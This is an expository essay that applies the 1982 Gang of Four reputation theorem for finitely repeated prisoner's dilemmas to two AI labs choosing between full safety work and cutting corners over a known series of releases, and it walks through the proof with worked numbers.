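# Can a small chance that one AI lab is committed to safety sustain cooperation up to a known final release?

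## The release game and why a known end undoes cooperation

The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Repeating the game can help, since a player can answer a defection in one round by defecting in the next, but under the standard theory it doesn't help if both players know which round is the last. However, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) proved in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that two self-interested players can cooperate through most of a long game of known length if there is a small probability that one of them is a committed reciprocator.

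Suppose two AI labs will each release ten more frontier models, at the same time as each other, and both know the tenth release is the last. After it, neither can reward or punish the other. Before each release, each lab chooses whether to do the full safety work (to be careful) or to skip part of it and ship sooner (to cut corners). Each learns the other's choice only after the release. Could a small chance that one of the labs is committed to safety keep both careful for most of the ten releases?

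The theorem applies to any two players whose payoffs fit the game, and it doesn't mention AI. Applying it to AI labs is doubtful until somebody has checked its assumptions against what labs are like. The question is still timely. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the leaders of Anthropic, SpaceX, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all endorsed a slower pace of development within a nine-hour period on 12 September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive started it that morning with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The essay committed Anthropic to only one step on its own, letting in outside evaluators, and left limits on the pace of development to coordination between companies.

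### What a release pays

Kreps and colleagues set the payoff of mutual cooperation at 1 and that of mutual defection at 0, and use the variables *a* and *b* for the other two. In the table, the lab's payoff comes first and its rival's second. The numbers in brackets are for a running example with *a* = 1.5 and *b* = -0.5.

| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab is careful** | 1, 1 | *b*, *a* (-0.5, 1.5) |
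| **Lab cuts corners** | *a*, *b* (1.5, -0.5) | 0, 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma when *a* is above 1, so that cutting corners is the better choice against a careful rival, and *b* is below 0, so that it is also the better choice against a rival who cuts corners. Kreps and colleagues add that *a* + *b* must be below 2. Otherwise the labs could do better by taking turns being careful than by both being careful every time. In the running example, taking turns gives each lab an average payoff of 0.5 per release, against 1 for steady care. With *a* = 3 the average would be 1.25, so mutual care would no longer be the best way to cooperate.

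These numbers measure what the lab itself cares about, so harm to the public counts only as far as it comes back to the lab. When both labs are careful, both ship later, so neither loses customers to the other by waiting, and the risk of an accident that would hurt them both stays low. A lab that cuts corners against a careful rival gets to market first and takes revenue from it, but adds some risk. The careful lab has paid for the safety work, ships late, and is still exposed to the risk from its rival's rushed model. If both rush, neither gains a lead and the shared risk is highest.

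With the running numbers in the table, being careful lowers a lab's payoff by 0.5 and raises its rival's by 1.5, whatever the rival does. The 0.5 is the delay and expense of being careful, minus what the lab itself gains from the lower risk. The 1.5 is the business the rival keeps plus the danger it avoids. These figures are illustrative and are not estimates for any actual company.

Recent economic models of AI development have the same ingredients. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm's profit rises with its own capabilities and falls with its rival's, and a disaster, possible once the leading firm has passed a safety threshold, ends the profits of both. Without the disaster, two firms advancing in step would both gain by going faster. Mutual restraint therefore benefits them only because of the shared risk, and if a lab's managers thought the risk negligible,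 the 1 and the 0 in the table might well change places. The table's payoffs also no longer hold if the risk is too high. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which presents an earlier model, found that when the danger is high relative to the profit from going on, a firm prefers to stop provided that its rival stops. That means *a* is below 1, which makes it a different game with different prospects. The prisoner's dilemma applies between these extremes, where the labs fear the shared risk enough to want mutual care but not enough to take care unprompted.

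Not all studies of AI races treat the danger as shared. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), paired volunteers chose between Safe and Unsafe development each round. An Unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and paid more immediately, but only that player risked a setback. In such a race, a rival's unsafe choices hurt a player only by putting the rival ahead.

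It is also debatable whether being careful puts a lab at a disadvantage. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. That is consistent with a disadvantage, though it is a chief executive's account of his own company. The same essay says that responsible practices attract recruits and sometimes customers, and that rivals then copy them. If these effects were strong enough, they would offset any disadvantage and there would be no dilemma, but the table assumes they are not.

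### Backward induction

Each lab's total is the sum of its payoffs over the ten releases, all weighted equally. That total is 10 if both labs are careful every time and 0 if both rush every time. Suppose both labs are opportunists, meaning that each is careful only when that maximises its own total payoff, and each knows this about the other. We can work out what they do by starting with the last release.

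Release 10 is the last, so neither lab has future cooperation to protect. By cutting corners, a lab gets 1.5 instead of 1 if its rival is careful, and 0 instead of -0.5 if its rival also cuts corners. Either way the lab gains 0.5, so both labs cut corners, whatever happened in the first nine releases.

Both labs will cut corners at release 10 whatever happens at release 9, so at release 9 neither can credibly promise to reward care or threaten to punish cutting corners. Each lab will get 0 from the rest of the game regardless of what it does now. Only the release 9 payoffs matter, and cutting corners is again better by 0.5.

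At release 8, the two later releases are worth 0 for the same reason, so both labs cut corners there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier release, back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction. If both labs will cut corners in each of the last *n* releases regardless of history, nothing they do in the release before those can affect the future, so they take the immediate gain and cut corners there too. Both labs cut corners in the last release regardless of history, so the argument holds for *n* = 1 and therefore for every *n*. With a thousand releases instead of ten, the labs still cut corners from the start, even though each forgoes 1,000 instead of 10.

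The length of the game matters only for how much the labs must know about each other. At the final release, a lab needs to know only its own payoffs. At release 9, it must also know that its rival is an opportunist to be sure what the rival will do at release 10. At release 8, it must know that the rival knows the same about it, since otherwise the rival might still see a reason to be careful at release 9. Each step back adds another layer of knowledge, so the labs need nine layers at the start of a ten-release game and 999 at the start of a thousand-release game. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Backward induction in a game of any length relies on common knowledge that both labs are opportunists.

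*Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the game, relays an objection from Włodek Rabinowicz and others that the argument above relies on a strong assumption, namely that the players go on believing in each other's rationality even after seeing evidence against it. If the labs had been careful for eight releases running, each would still have to be certain that the other would cut corners at the ninth, although it had never yet done so. But if a run of unexpected care would make the rival less certain, an opportunist might gain by being careful for a while.

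A Nash equilibrium is a pair of plans in which neither player would gain by changing only its own plan. The textbook treatment in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information* (Rasmusen, 2005) shows that every Nash equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known end leads to defection in every round, including equilibria that rest on threats nobody would carry out. It also shows that always defecting is not the best plan against every opponent, although defecting is always best in a single round. For example, a rival might stay careful until somebody cuts corners and then cut corners for good. Against that rival, a lab that cuts corners from the start earns 1.5 over the ten releases, while a lab that is careful nine times and cuts corners at the tenth earns 10.5. Cutting corners from the start is right only because each lab is sure that it does not face such a rival.

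People who play the game for money or points mostly do not behave as the theory predicts. In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had a pair of colleagues play it a hundred times, and the pair did not settle into constant defection. By the 1980s researchers had run a very large number of such experiments, and Kreps and colleagues noted that both players commonly cooperate for at least some time and end up better off than they would by always defecting. Given these results, they called it "disturbing" that constant defection was the only outcome the theory predicted. They sought to explain the cooperation by changing what their model assumed the players know, while still assuming that players are rational and self-interested.

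### Types and reputations

In the modified game, a lab is either an opportunist or a reciprocator, and it knows its own type but its rival does not. A reciprocator plays tit-for-tat. It is careful at the first release and then does whatever its rival did at the previous one. If the rival cuts corners only at release 4, the reciprocator cuts corners only at release 5. It follows this rule even when doing so lowers its payoff. At release 10, a reciprocator whose rival was careful at release 9 is careful too, giving up the 0.5 that an opportunist would gain by cutting corners. An opportunist can therefore imitate a reciprocator for a while, but not to the end.

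The prior, *p* (δ in the 1982 paper), is the probability that the rival assigns to the lab being a reciprocator before the first release. The rival updates this probability over the releases based on what it sees the lab do, and the current value is the lab's reputation. Under Bayes' rule, the updated value is the probability that the lab is a reciprocator and acts as observed, divided by the total probability of observing that action.

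Suppose the rival's prior that the lab is a reciprocator is 5%. A reciprocator would certainly be careful at the coming release, and the rival thinks an opportunist would be careful with probability one half. If the lab is careful, its reputation rises to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5), or about 9.5%. Another careful release on the same terms raises it to about 17%. If the lab cuts corners when a reciprocator would not have, its reputation drops to zero. If the rival expects even an opportunist to be careful for certain, it learns nothing from a careful release, and the reputation stays at 5%.

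The one half in that example was an assumption. In a full solution, it has to follow from the opportunist's own calculation, which depends on how the rival will respond, and that response depends on the opportunist's reputation. Kreps and Wilson (1982) solved a related game in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*. A chain store faces a series of would-be competitors and can either fight each newcomer at a loss or give way. Backward induction again implies that it never fights. But in their numerical example, the newcomers believe there is a one in ten chance that the store enjoys fighting. An ordinary store challenged when four newcomers remain then fights with probability 7/9. If it fights, Bayes' rule raises its reputation for toughness from 1/10 to 1/8, the level at which the next newcomer is indifferent between entering and staying out. Any other probability of fighting would make the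 players' plans inconsistent with their beliefs.

*Sequential Equilibria* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) defines a sequential equilibrium as a plan for each player, together with each player's beliefs at every point where that player has to choose. The beliefs must follow from the plans by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. Given those beliefs and the other player's plan, each plan must be the best available from every point onward, including points that the game would never reach if everyone kept to their plans. Because the plans must be best even at those unreached points, a lab cannot deter its rival with a threat that it would not want to carry out when the time came.

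Bayes' rule is undefined when a player does something that the plans gave no chance of happening, because applying it would mean dividing zero by zero. The equilibrium concept leaves some freedom in what players believe after such a surprise, and in many games much depends on those beliefs. In the release game with tit-for-tat, however, a reciprocator never cuts corners first, so a lab that does must be an opportunist. If its rival is also known to be an opportunist, the two are back in the earlier game with common knowledge, and both cut corners at every remaining release.

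## The 1982 theorem and its proof

An opportunist that cuts corners before its rival does gains at one release but loses all later cooperation, so it loses more when more cooperation lay ahead. Kreps and colleagues proved that for any prior probability of a reciprocator above zero, however small, an opportunist always does better to keep imitating a reciprocator when enough releases are left. Their proof is short, and most of it needs only arithmetic.

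### What the theorem claims

Kreps and colleagues call this version of the game Model 1. Two labs make *N* joint releases with the payoffs in the table above. One of them, which we call "the lab", is a reciprocator with probability *p* and an opportunist otherwise, and only it knows which. The other, "the rival", is an opportunist, and both labs know this. As before, each adds up its payoffs without discounting and sees what the other chose after each release.

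A reciprocator in Model 1 can only play tit-for-tat. Kreps and colleagues mention an alternative in which it can choose any plan, but its payoffs make tit-for-tat strictly best. Their results still hold then, though the proof is slightly more complex.

The theorem is that in every sequential equilibrium, the number of releases at which either side cuts corners is below a constant that depends on *p*, *a* and *b*, but not on *N*. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, calls this the Gang of Four theorem, after its four authors, and illustrates it with a constant of 2,500. A game of 2,500 rounds might then have a defection in every round, but a game of 10,000 must have at least 7,500 rounds without one. As the game gets longer, the share of rounds with full cooperation approaches one.

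The theorem of Kreps and colleagues covers every sequential equilibrium, so it rules out constant defection as an equilibrium as well as showing that cooperation is possible. Mailath (2007), in *Reputation Effects*, describes it as the first example of a reputation effect, in which a small doubt about a player makes long cooperation an equilibrium and stops constant defection from being one. In Mailath's account each player doubts the other, but the 1982 proof needs doubt about only one of them.

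Constant defection cannot be an equilibrium. Suppose both sides expected an opportunist to cut corners at every release. Then a single careful release would convince the rival that the lab was a reciprocator, since no opportunist would have done it. Against a known reciprocator, the rival does best by being careful until the last release. In a game of 100 releases with the running payoffs, an opportunist could therefore give up 0.5 at the first release and gain more than 90 over the rest. It would do so, which contradicts the original expectation. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, makes the same point about the chain store. If ordinary stores never fought, one fight would make the newcomers certain that the store was tough and keep all the later ones out.

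How small a chance is enough depends on the length of the game, which here is the number of releases. Weinstein and Yildiz (2016), in *Reputation without commitment in finitely repeated games*, describe two limits. If we fix any positive chance of commitment and lengthen the game, cooperation eventually prevails. If we fix the length and let the chance shrink towards zero, the players' payoffs approach those of constant defection, so for any given number of releases some chances are too small to matter.

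### Why the rival takes the risk

Rasmusen uses an example with 10,001 rounds to explain why the rival should be careful even though it thinks it is probably facing an opportunist. In his version, each player gets 5 from mutual cooperation and 0 from mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 10 and the other player gets -5. There is a 1% chance that the first player is committed to cooperating until the second player defects, and then defecting for good. This type is less forgiving than tit-for-tat, but the reasoning is similar.

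Suppose, as the worst case, that an uncommitted first player would defect in every round. The second player could cooperate until the last round and then defect, switching earlier only if the first player defected. This strategy earns 50,010 against a committed player. Against an uncommitted one, it loses 5 in the first round and earns nothing afterwards. Its expected payoff is 495.15, compared with 0.1 for defecting throughout. The second player should therefore cooperate at the start, even with a 99% chance that the first player will exploit it.

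But if the second player is going to cooperate, an uncommitted first player does better by cooperating too until close to the end. Rasmusen stops there, since each player would then adjust to the other again and the example doesn't settle where they end up. The example does establish that the second player cooperates in the first round, because doing so risks a loss in only one round for a possible gain over thousands.

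Kreps and colleagues prove that each side can guarantee itself a certain payoff in any equilibrium, and then rule out behaviour that would earn less. They don't write down an equilibrium in full because play near the end is so complex, but a general result of Kreps and Wilson shows that one exists.

### Exposure ends cooperation for good

Let *n* be the number of releases left, counting the one the labs are about to make, and let *q* be the lab's reputation at that point. Our worked example uses the running payoffs (*a* = 1.5, *b* = -0.5), 100 releases and a prior of 20%, which isn't very small but keeps the numbers manageable.

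Step 1 of the proof shows that if it becomes common knowledge that the lab is an opportunist, both sides cut corners at every remaining release and each gets 0 from then on. This follows by backward induction, because the rival can now be sure that the lab will cut corners at the final release. Before the lab was exposed, the rival's uncertainty about that release blocked the argument.

Since both sides see every choice, an opportunist that cuts corners after its rival was careful makes its type common knowledge immediately.

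A lab also reveals that it is not a reciprocator if it is careful right after its rival cuts corners, because a reciprocator would cut corners in return. Step 2 is that an opportunist never does this. Being careful would lower its payoff now and leave it with 0 for the rest of the game. Cutting corners gives it a higher payoff now, and it can still get at least 0 later by continuing to cut corners. So an opportunist answers a defection with a defection, as a reciprocator does.

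An opportunist can therefore depart from tit-for-tat only by cutting corners after its rival has been careful. The rest of the proof is about when that could benefit the opportunist.

### What each side can guarantee itself

Step 3 gives the rival a minimum payoff when it was careful at the previous release, or when the game is just starting. One plan open to it is to be careful until the lab cuts corners and then to cut corners for good. If the lab is a reciprocator, the two are careful together at all *n* releases and the rival gets *n*. If the lab is an opportunist, the worst that can happen is that it cuts corners immediately. The rival then gets *b* once and at least 0 afterwards. The first case has probability *q*, so the rival's expected payoff is at least

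*qn* + *b*.

The exact figure is slightly higher, because the rival loses *b* only if the lab is an opportunist. Kreps and colleagues round it down to keep the formula simple. In equilibrium, the rival must earn at least this much, since otherwise it would switch to the plan just described. In the worked example, the rival's expected payoff at the outset is at least 0.2 × 100 - 0.5 = 19.5.

If the rival cut corners at the previous release, it first has to make up for it. Both types of lab will cut corners now, so the rival learns nothing about which type it faces, and the lab's reputation stays at *q*. By being careful anyway, the rival gets *b* at this release and restores the tit-for-tat player's cooperation. It then has *n* - 1 releases left and is in the position of a player who has just been careful. Step 4 adds the two parts together, for a minimum of

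*q*(*n* - 1) + 2*b*.

With 100 releases left in the example, that is 18.8. The rival loses little from an early lapse, because a reciprocator retaliates for only one release.

Step 5 uses these minimums to derive one for the lab itself when it is an opportunist. Suppose the lab plays tit-for-tat to the very end, even if its equilibrium strategy differs, while the rival follows its own equilibrium plan. This can only benefit the rival, because the lab's one possible departure from tit-for-tat would have been to cut corners against a careful rival, which immediately lowers the rival's payoff and ends all cooperation. So the rival still gets at least the smaller of the two minimums above. Since both types of lab now behave the same way, the rival gets at least that much on average against the opportunist as well as against a true reciprocator.

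The lab's payoff can't be far behind the rival's. The two get the same amount whenever they make the same choice. They get different amounts at the start of a run of cut corners, when the rival gets *a* and the lab gets *b*, and at the end of it, when the rival returns to being careful and the payoffs are the other way round. The differences cancel in pairs, with at most one left over. A tit-for-tat player therefore finishes at most *a* - *b* behind its opponent, however long they play. Subtracting this from the smaller minimum gives the opportunist at least

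*q*(*n* - 1) + 3*b* - *a*.

In the example, the difference is at most 2, so an opportunist can count on 16.8 from the start. This is much less than the 100 it would get from steady mutual care, but much more than 1.5, the most it can get by cutting corners against a careful rival and being exposed.

### When imitation is certain

Step 6 compares those two payoffs at any point in the game. Suppose that the rival has just been careful and that *n* releases are left. If the lab cuts corners, it gets at most *a* now and 0 afterwards. If it is careful, it gets at least *b* now. There are then *n* - 1 releases left, and its reputation is no lower than before, so the minimum from Step 5 applies with one release fewer. Being careful is certainly better if

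*b* + *q*(*n* - 2) + 3*b* - *a* > *a*,

which is the same as

*n* > (2*a* - 4*b* + 2*q*)/*q*.

An opportunist plays tit-for-tat with certainty while the number of releases remaining is above this threshold. With a reputation of 20% and the running payoffs, the threshold is 27, so an opportunist in a 100-release game behaves exactly like a reciprocator for the first 73 releases.

Since the rival expects this of both types, the lab's reputation stays at *p* throughout this part of the game. After 70 careful releases, the rival still puts the chance that the lab is a reciprocator at 20%. Reputation rose in the earlier example only because opportunists were careful half of the time, whereas here they are careful whenever their rival has been.

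So if two labs were playing this game, a long record of full safety work by one lab would not be evidence that it was committed to safety. Its rival would be careful without such evidence, because of how the lab would respond, and committed and uncommitted labs respond alike for most of the game. Rasmusen observes that the second player may know the first is very probably pretending, and doesn't care as long as the pretence continues.

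### Counting the releases where somebody cuts corners

So far the proof has settled only what the lab does early in the game, which is to copy its rival. The rival might still cut corners from time to time. Step 7 limits how often. Let *M* be the threshold just derived, with the reputation at its starting value:

*M* = (2*a* - 4*b* + 2*p*)/*p*.

Suppose that the rival starts to cut corners while more than *M* releases remain, and returns to being careful *m* releases later. It gets *a* at the first release, because the lab is still careful, and 0 at each release where both cut corners. When the rival returns to being careful, it gets *b*, because the lab copies its previous move and cuts corners. The rival earns *a* + *b* over these *m* + 1 releases, but would have earned *m* + 1 by staying careful. Its loss is *m* + 1 - *a* - *b*. With the running payoffs, this is exactly 1 for each release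 at which the rival cut corners. In general, the loss per such release is at least the smaller of 2 - *a* - *b* and 1.

The proof requires *a* + *b* to be below 2. If *a* + *b* equalled 2, a player facing tit-for-tat could cut corners at one release and make up for it at the next without losing anything, and the proof would not limit how often it did so.

Kreps and colleagues then compare two limits on the rival's total. By being careful until the lab cuts corners, and cutting corners after that, the rival can get at least *N* - *M* + *b*, since the lab will not cut corners first until *M* releases or fewer remain. If instead the rival cuts corners *k* times before then, the most it can get is about *N* minus *k* times the loss per release. A rival that cut corners too often would fall below what steady care could guarantee it, so *k* can't be large. The *N* appears in both limits and cancels.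 What remains is

*k* < (2*a* - 5*b* + 2*p*)/(*p* × min{2 - *a* - *b*, 1}).

Each of these lapses provokes one from the lab at the next release, so there may be up to 2*k* early releases where somebody cuts corners. Adding the last *M* releases, about which the proof assumes nothing, gives the constant in the theorem:

(2*a* - 4*b* + 2*p*)/*p* + 2(2*a* - 5*b* + 2*p*)/(*p* × min{2 - *a* - *b*, 1}).

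In the worked example, this comes to 27 + 59 = 86, so at least 14 of the 100 releases must be careful on both sides. That is a weak guarantee, but the total would still be 86 in a game of 1,000 releases, where at least 914 would have to be careful on both sides.

The results so far hold in every sequential equilibrium. However, the constant limits how many releases involve cut corners, but not when they occur. An equilibrium might have the rival cut corners at the third release, for example. Doing so would hurt the rival at that release, so both sides would have to expect the later game to go better for the rival than if it had been careful. The first seven steps don't rule this out.

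Step 8 rules out an early bout of cut corners, but it needs an extra assumption. Kreps and colleagues consider only equilibria that are not Pareto-dominated, which means that no other sequential equilibrium makes one side better off without making the other worse off. If an equilibrium has an early bout of cut corners, removing the bout and letting both sides go on as if it had never happened gives another equilibrium. Both sides prefer the new equilibrium, because the bout hurts the lab as much as it hurts the rival, so the original was dominated. In an equilibrium that is not dominated, both sides are therefore careful at every release while more than 1 + *M* remain. In the example, those are the first 72 releases out of 100.

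The extra assumption is reasonable for two companies that can talk to each other and see that an arrangement hurts both, but rationality alone doesn't imply it. Two rational labs could be stuck in the worse equilibrium if each expected the other to keep to it. A forecast that cooperation would be unbroken until near the end therefore depends on Step 8. Without that step, the theorem supports only the claim that labs rarely cut corners in a long enough game.

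### How loose the bound is

Kreps and colleagues warn that their limits aren't tight, which they say "suggests the need for further work". In their example, *a* = 1.5, *b* = -1, and the lab is certain to be a reciprocator (*p* = 1). The formula in Step 8 then allows the rival to cut corners in the last ten releases, but a rival that knows it is facing a reciprocator should cut corners only in the very last one.

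Part of the slack comes from Step 6, which calculates the payoff from cutting corners as if the rival were careful at that release, and the payoff from being careful as if the rival were cutting corners. The rival can't do both, because it chooses at the same time as the lab and can't react until the next release. With the running payoffs, being careful lowers the lab's payoff at that release by only 0.5, whatever the rival does, while the proof allows for a drop of 2. Correcting this alone would lower the threshold in the worked example from 27 to 19.5. The minimums in the earlier steps involve more rounding of the same kind.

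The gap may be larger when the prior is very small. The threshold *M* is roughly proportional to 1/*p*, so making a reciprocator a thousand times less likely makes *M* about a thousand times larger. Chain-store games, which economists have solved in more detail, behave quite differently. In the version Wolitzky teaches, the newcomers stay out until a final phase whose length grows only logarithmically as the prior shrinks.

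In Milgrom and Roberts's version (*Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, 1982), a store that fights every newcomer will have to fight only a limited number before the rest stay away. In one of their examples, the limit is four if newcomers think there is about one chance in a thousand that the store is bound to fight, and nine if they think the chance is one in a million.

It would be risky to infer from the chain-store game that the true end phase of the release game is far shorter than *M* when the prior is small. Each newcomer in the chain-store game makes a single decision and has no future to protect, whereas the rival in the release game also plays to the end and has its own reasons to cut corners first. But the formula gives an upper limit on the number of releases with cut corners, and the true number may be lower. The proof, if anything, understates how much cooperation a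 small doubt can support.

### When both labs know the truth

Kreps and colleagues describe an extension of the theorem in which the lab is an opportunist and the rival knows it, yet the two still cooperate until near the end. They can do so because the lab's opportunism is not common knowledge. The simplest version of this extension has three possible states of the world.

| State | What the lab is | Whether the rival knows |
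|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reciprocator | No |
| 2 | Opportunist | No |
| 3 | Opportunist | Yes |

The lab knows its own type but not what the rival knows, so it cannot tell state 2 from state 3. The rival cannot tell state 1 from state 2, but it recognises state 3. Suppose that state 3 is very likely and is the true state. The rival then knows that the lab is an opportunist. But the lab thinks the rival may still be in doubt, in which case imitating a reciprocator would benefit the lab. Because it must act the same way in states 2 and 3, it plays tit-for-tat. The rival knows this is an imitation, but the lab will stay careful as long as the rival plays along, so neither gains by ending the pretence early.

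Kreps and colleagues state this result without writing out the proof. Milgrom and Roberts, in an appendix to their companion paper, work through a small case of the same kind with numbers. An established firm faces two possible competitors, one after the other. In state *a* it is a predator and fights automatically. In states *b* and *c* it is an ordinary firm, for which a fight costs 0.2, sharing a market brings 0 and having the market to itself brings 1. A competitor gets 1 if it enters and shares the market, 0 if it enters and meets a fight, and 0.8 if it stays out. The three states are equally likely. (These letters name states, and have nothing to do with the payoffs *a* and *b*.)

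The first competitor always knows the true state. The second cannot tell *a* from *b*. The firm knows whether it is a predator, but when it is not, it cannot tell *b* from *c*. Suppose the true state is *c*, so both competitors know they are facing an ordinary firm, and the first one enters. If the firm shares the market, the second competitor will enter as well, and the firm gets 0 in total. If it fights, it loses 0.2. In state *c* fighting achieves nothing, because the second competitor knows the truth and enters anyway. But in state *b* the second competitor would still be unsure whether the firm is a predator. It would stay out, because entering would be worth 0.5 to it on average and staying out is worth 0.8. The firm would then gain 1. The firm considers *b* and *c* equally likely, so fighting is worth 0.3 on average, and it fights.

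The first competitor can work all this out, so it stays out, even though it knows that the firm would rather share the market, the firm knows that it knows, and so on without end. The threat works because the firm is unsure what somebody else knows. In this example the firm needs to give state *b* a probability of more than 0.2 for the fight to be worthwhile. That is a fairly large doubt, but the firm has only one later market to protect. With many markets or releases still to come, it would have more to gain, and a smaller doubt could be enough.

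Kreps and colleagues then add a fourth state to the release game. In this state, the lab is an opportunist, the rival knows it, and the lab knows that the rival knows, but the rival is not sure the lab knows that it has been found out. The lab imitates a reciprocator with no hope of fooling the rival, but expects the rival to respond as if it were fooled. The rival does so because it thinks the lab may still believe the deception is working. They add that further layers of knowledge could be added in the same way forever. Cooperation until near the end remains rational as long as it is not common knowledge that the lab is an opportunist.

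For two AI companies, this would mean that cooperation can survive private distrust. The managers of each might be convinced that the other would skip safety work as soon as doing so benefited it, and might even suspect that the other had guessed this, yet both companies could still be careful for most of the game. An event that neither could pretend to have missed would be much more dangerous. If a newspaper printed an internal memo in which the lab's managers planned to cut corners near the end, the rival might learn nothing new, but each company would now know that the other had read the memo. By Step 1, both would then cut corners from the next release on.

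## What "committed to safety" has to mean

In Model 1 the committed lab plays tit-for-tat, so it cuts corners after its rival does. Most people who call a company committed to safety mean instead that it does the full safety work on principle, or that it cares more about safety than its competitors do. But the chance that a lab is committed in either of these senses, however large, doesn't make an opportunistic rival any more careful.

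### Careful whatever the rival does

Suppose the lab is either an opportunist or a principled company that is careful at every release, whatever anyone else does. As in Model 1, the rival is an opportunist and both labs know it. Nothing the rival does can change a principled lab's next choice, so the rival cuts corners every time and earns 1.5 per release instead of the 1 it would get for being careful. Over ten releases, it earns 15 instead of 10.

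An opportunist gains nothing by passing for such a lab. At the final release the rival will cut corners whether or not it thinks the lab is principled, so a good reputation doesn't help there. Backward induction then works as it did when there was no doubt about the lab's type, and the rival and an opportunist lab both cut corners from the start. Even if the rival began 99% sure that the lab was principled, it would cut corners in all ten releases, and an opportunist that imitated the principled lab throughout would finish with -5 instead of 0.

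Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1996) draw the same distinction in *Cooperation without Reputation*. They call players who prefer to cooperate whatever the other does "dominant strategy altruists", and point out that such players give nobody a reason to build a reputation. Weinstein and Yildiz note that adding a type that always cooperates, or one that always defects, does not change how rational players behave in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the chain-store game a fixed habit was enough to deter entry, because a store that always fights makes entry unprofitable. But a lab that is always careful does not deter its rival from defecting, because it will stay careful whatever the rival does.

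A principled lab still does some good, because one of the two models is safe at every release, whatever the rival does. But the lab's example can't get the rival to make its model safe too.

### A lab that gets more out of being careful

If the committed lab is an ordinary maximiser that values safety more than the table assumes, its preferences can't produce tit-for-tat, at least when it knows its own payoffs. At the final release, a lab that adds up its payoffs release by release cares about what its rival is doing now, while a tit-for-tat player responds to what the rival did last time. Kreps and colleagues therefore ask, in their Model 2, whether cooperation can survive if the only doubt is about the payoffs in each round.

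How the extra value arises affects how the lab behaves. Cooper and colleagues describe a "warm glow", a fixed bonus that a player gets from cooperating. With the running payoffs, being careful lowers a lab's payoff by 0.5 whatever its rival does, so a bonus below 0.5 leaves the lab an opportunist and a bonus above 0.5 turns it directly into the principled lab. In their own experiment, cooperating lowered a player's payoff by 200 points if the partner cooperated and by 350 if the partner didn't. A bonus of, say, 300 would therefore produce a player who cooperates only when the partner seems likely to, which Cooper and colleagues call a "best response altruist".

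With the running payoffs, the bonus produces a lab like that only if it depends on what the rival does. Kreps and colleagues suppose that the unusual type "enjoys" cooperation when it meets with cooperation. If mutual care is worth 3 to this lab instead of 1, and its other payoffs are unchanged, the lab does better by being careful when its rival is careful (3 rather than 1.5) and by cutting corners when its rival cuts them (0 rather than -0.5). On the scale Kreps and colleagues use, where mutual care is always worth 1, this lab's *a* is below 1.

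Now suppose everyone knows that the rival's payoffs are those in the table, and only the lab's are in doubt. The rival is certain to cut corners at the final release, so the lab does too, even if it would have liked both of them to be careful. The lab's choice at the final release depends only on its own preferences, not on what happened earlier, so at release 9 the rival has no future cooperation to protect and cuts corners again. Kreps and colleagues report that the only sequential equilibrium has both sides cutting corners throughout, and that the same argument rules out cooperation under any other doubt confined to one player's round payoffs.

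So the lab's sincerity isn't enough to sustain cooperation. Even if the lab valued mutual care at three times the usual figure, and its rival were nearly sure of this, both would still rush every release, because both know that the rival doesn't value mutual care as highly.

Small uncertainty about both labs' payoffs doesn't sustain cooperation either. Weinstein and Yildiz prove that if it is common knowledge that everyone's round payoffs are close enough to those of a prisoner's dilemma, all players defect in every round, however long the game. In the release game, cutting corners is better by 0.5 in either column of the table. If every payoff is off by less than 0.25, cutting corners remains better for every possible type of lab, and backward induction still leads both labs to cut corners in every round. A tiny chance that a lab is of a very different type, however, can sustain cooperation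 in a long game.

Weinstein and Yildiz also get around the limits of Model 2. They show that a player who only adds up round payoffs can be led to follow any plan, including tit-for-tat, provided that payoffs may vary a lot and some players don't know their own. In their construction, the player thinks its choices affect its payoff only if it has met one of several very unlikely opponents, so it plans only for them. It is plausible that AI labs don't know their own payoffs, since they may well be unsure how much a rushed release would hurt them. The rest of the construction is less plausible for a company because it requires intricate beliefs and many extra types. Weinstein and Yildiz leave open whether their result holds when every player knows its own payoffs.

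### When each lab has doubts about the other

Model 2 gives a better result if each lab thinks there is a small chance that the other enjoys it when both are careful. Kreps and colleagues say that there is then an equilibrium in which both labs are careful until the last few releases. If either lab ever cuts corners, the other becomes certain that it is an opportunist, and both cut corners from then on.

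Cooper and colleagues work through a two-round case, restated here for two releases. Suppose that both types of lab are careful at the first release. At the second, opportunists cut corners, while labs that enjoy mutual care are careful again unless someone has already cut corners. An opportunist that follows this plan gets 1 at the first release. At the second, it gets 1.5 if its rival enjoys mutual care, which has probability *r*, and 0 otherwise, so its expected total is 1 + 1.5*r*. If it cut corners at the first release instead, it would get 1.5 and then 0. The plan is therefore worth following if *r* is at least one third.

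The unusual type must also value mutual care enough to risk being the only careful lab. At the second release, it meets another of its kind with probability *r*. If *r* is one third, being careful brings it 3 × 1/3 - 0.5 × 2/3, or about 0.67, while cutting corners would bring 0.5, so it is careful. If mutual care were worth only 2 to it, being careful would bring about 0.33, so it would cut corners and the arrangement would fail.

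However, constant defection is also an equilibrium, even in a long game. If every type of lab expects the other to cut corners, even a lab that enjoys mutual care does best to cut corners. In Model 1 a single careful release upset this pattern, because a known tit-for-tat player stays careful if treated well. In Model 2 the same act might convince the rival that the lab enjoys mutual care, but such a lab will still cut corners if it expects the rival to. Kreps and colleagues call the cooperation here "boot-strapping". They think one might defend the cooperative equilibrium because it is better for both sides, but they can't show that the players will end up in it.

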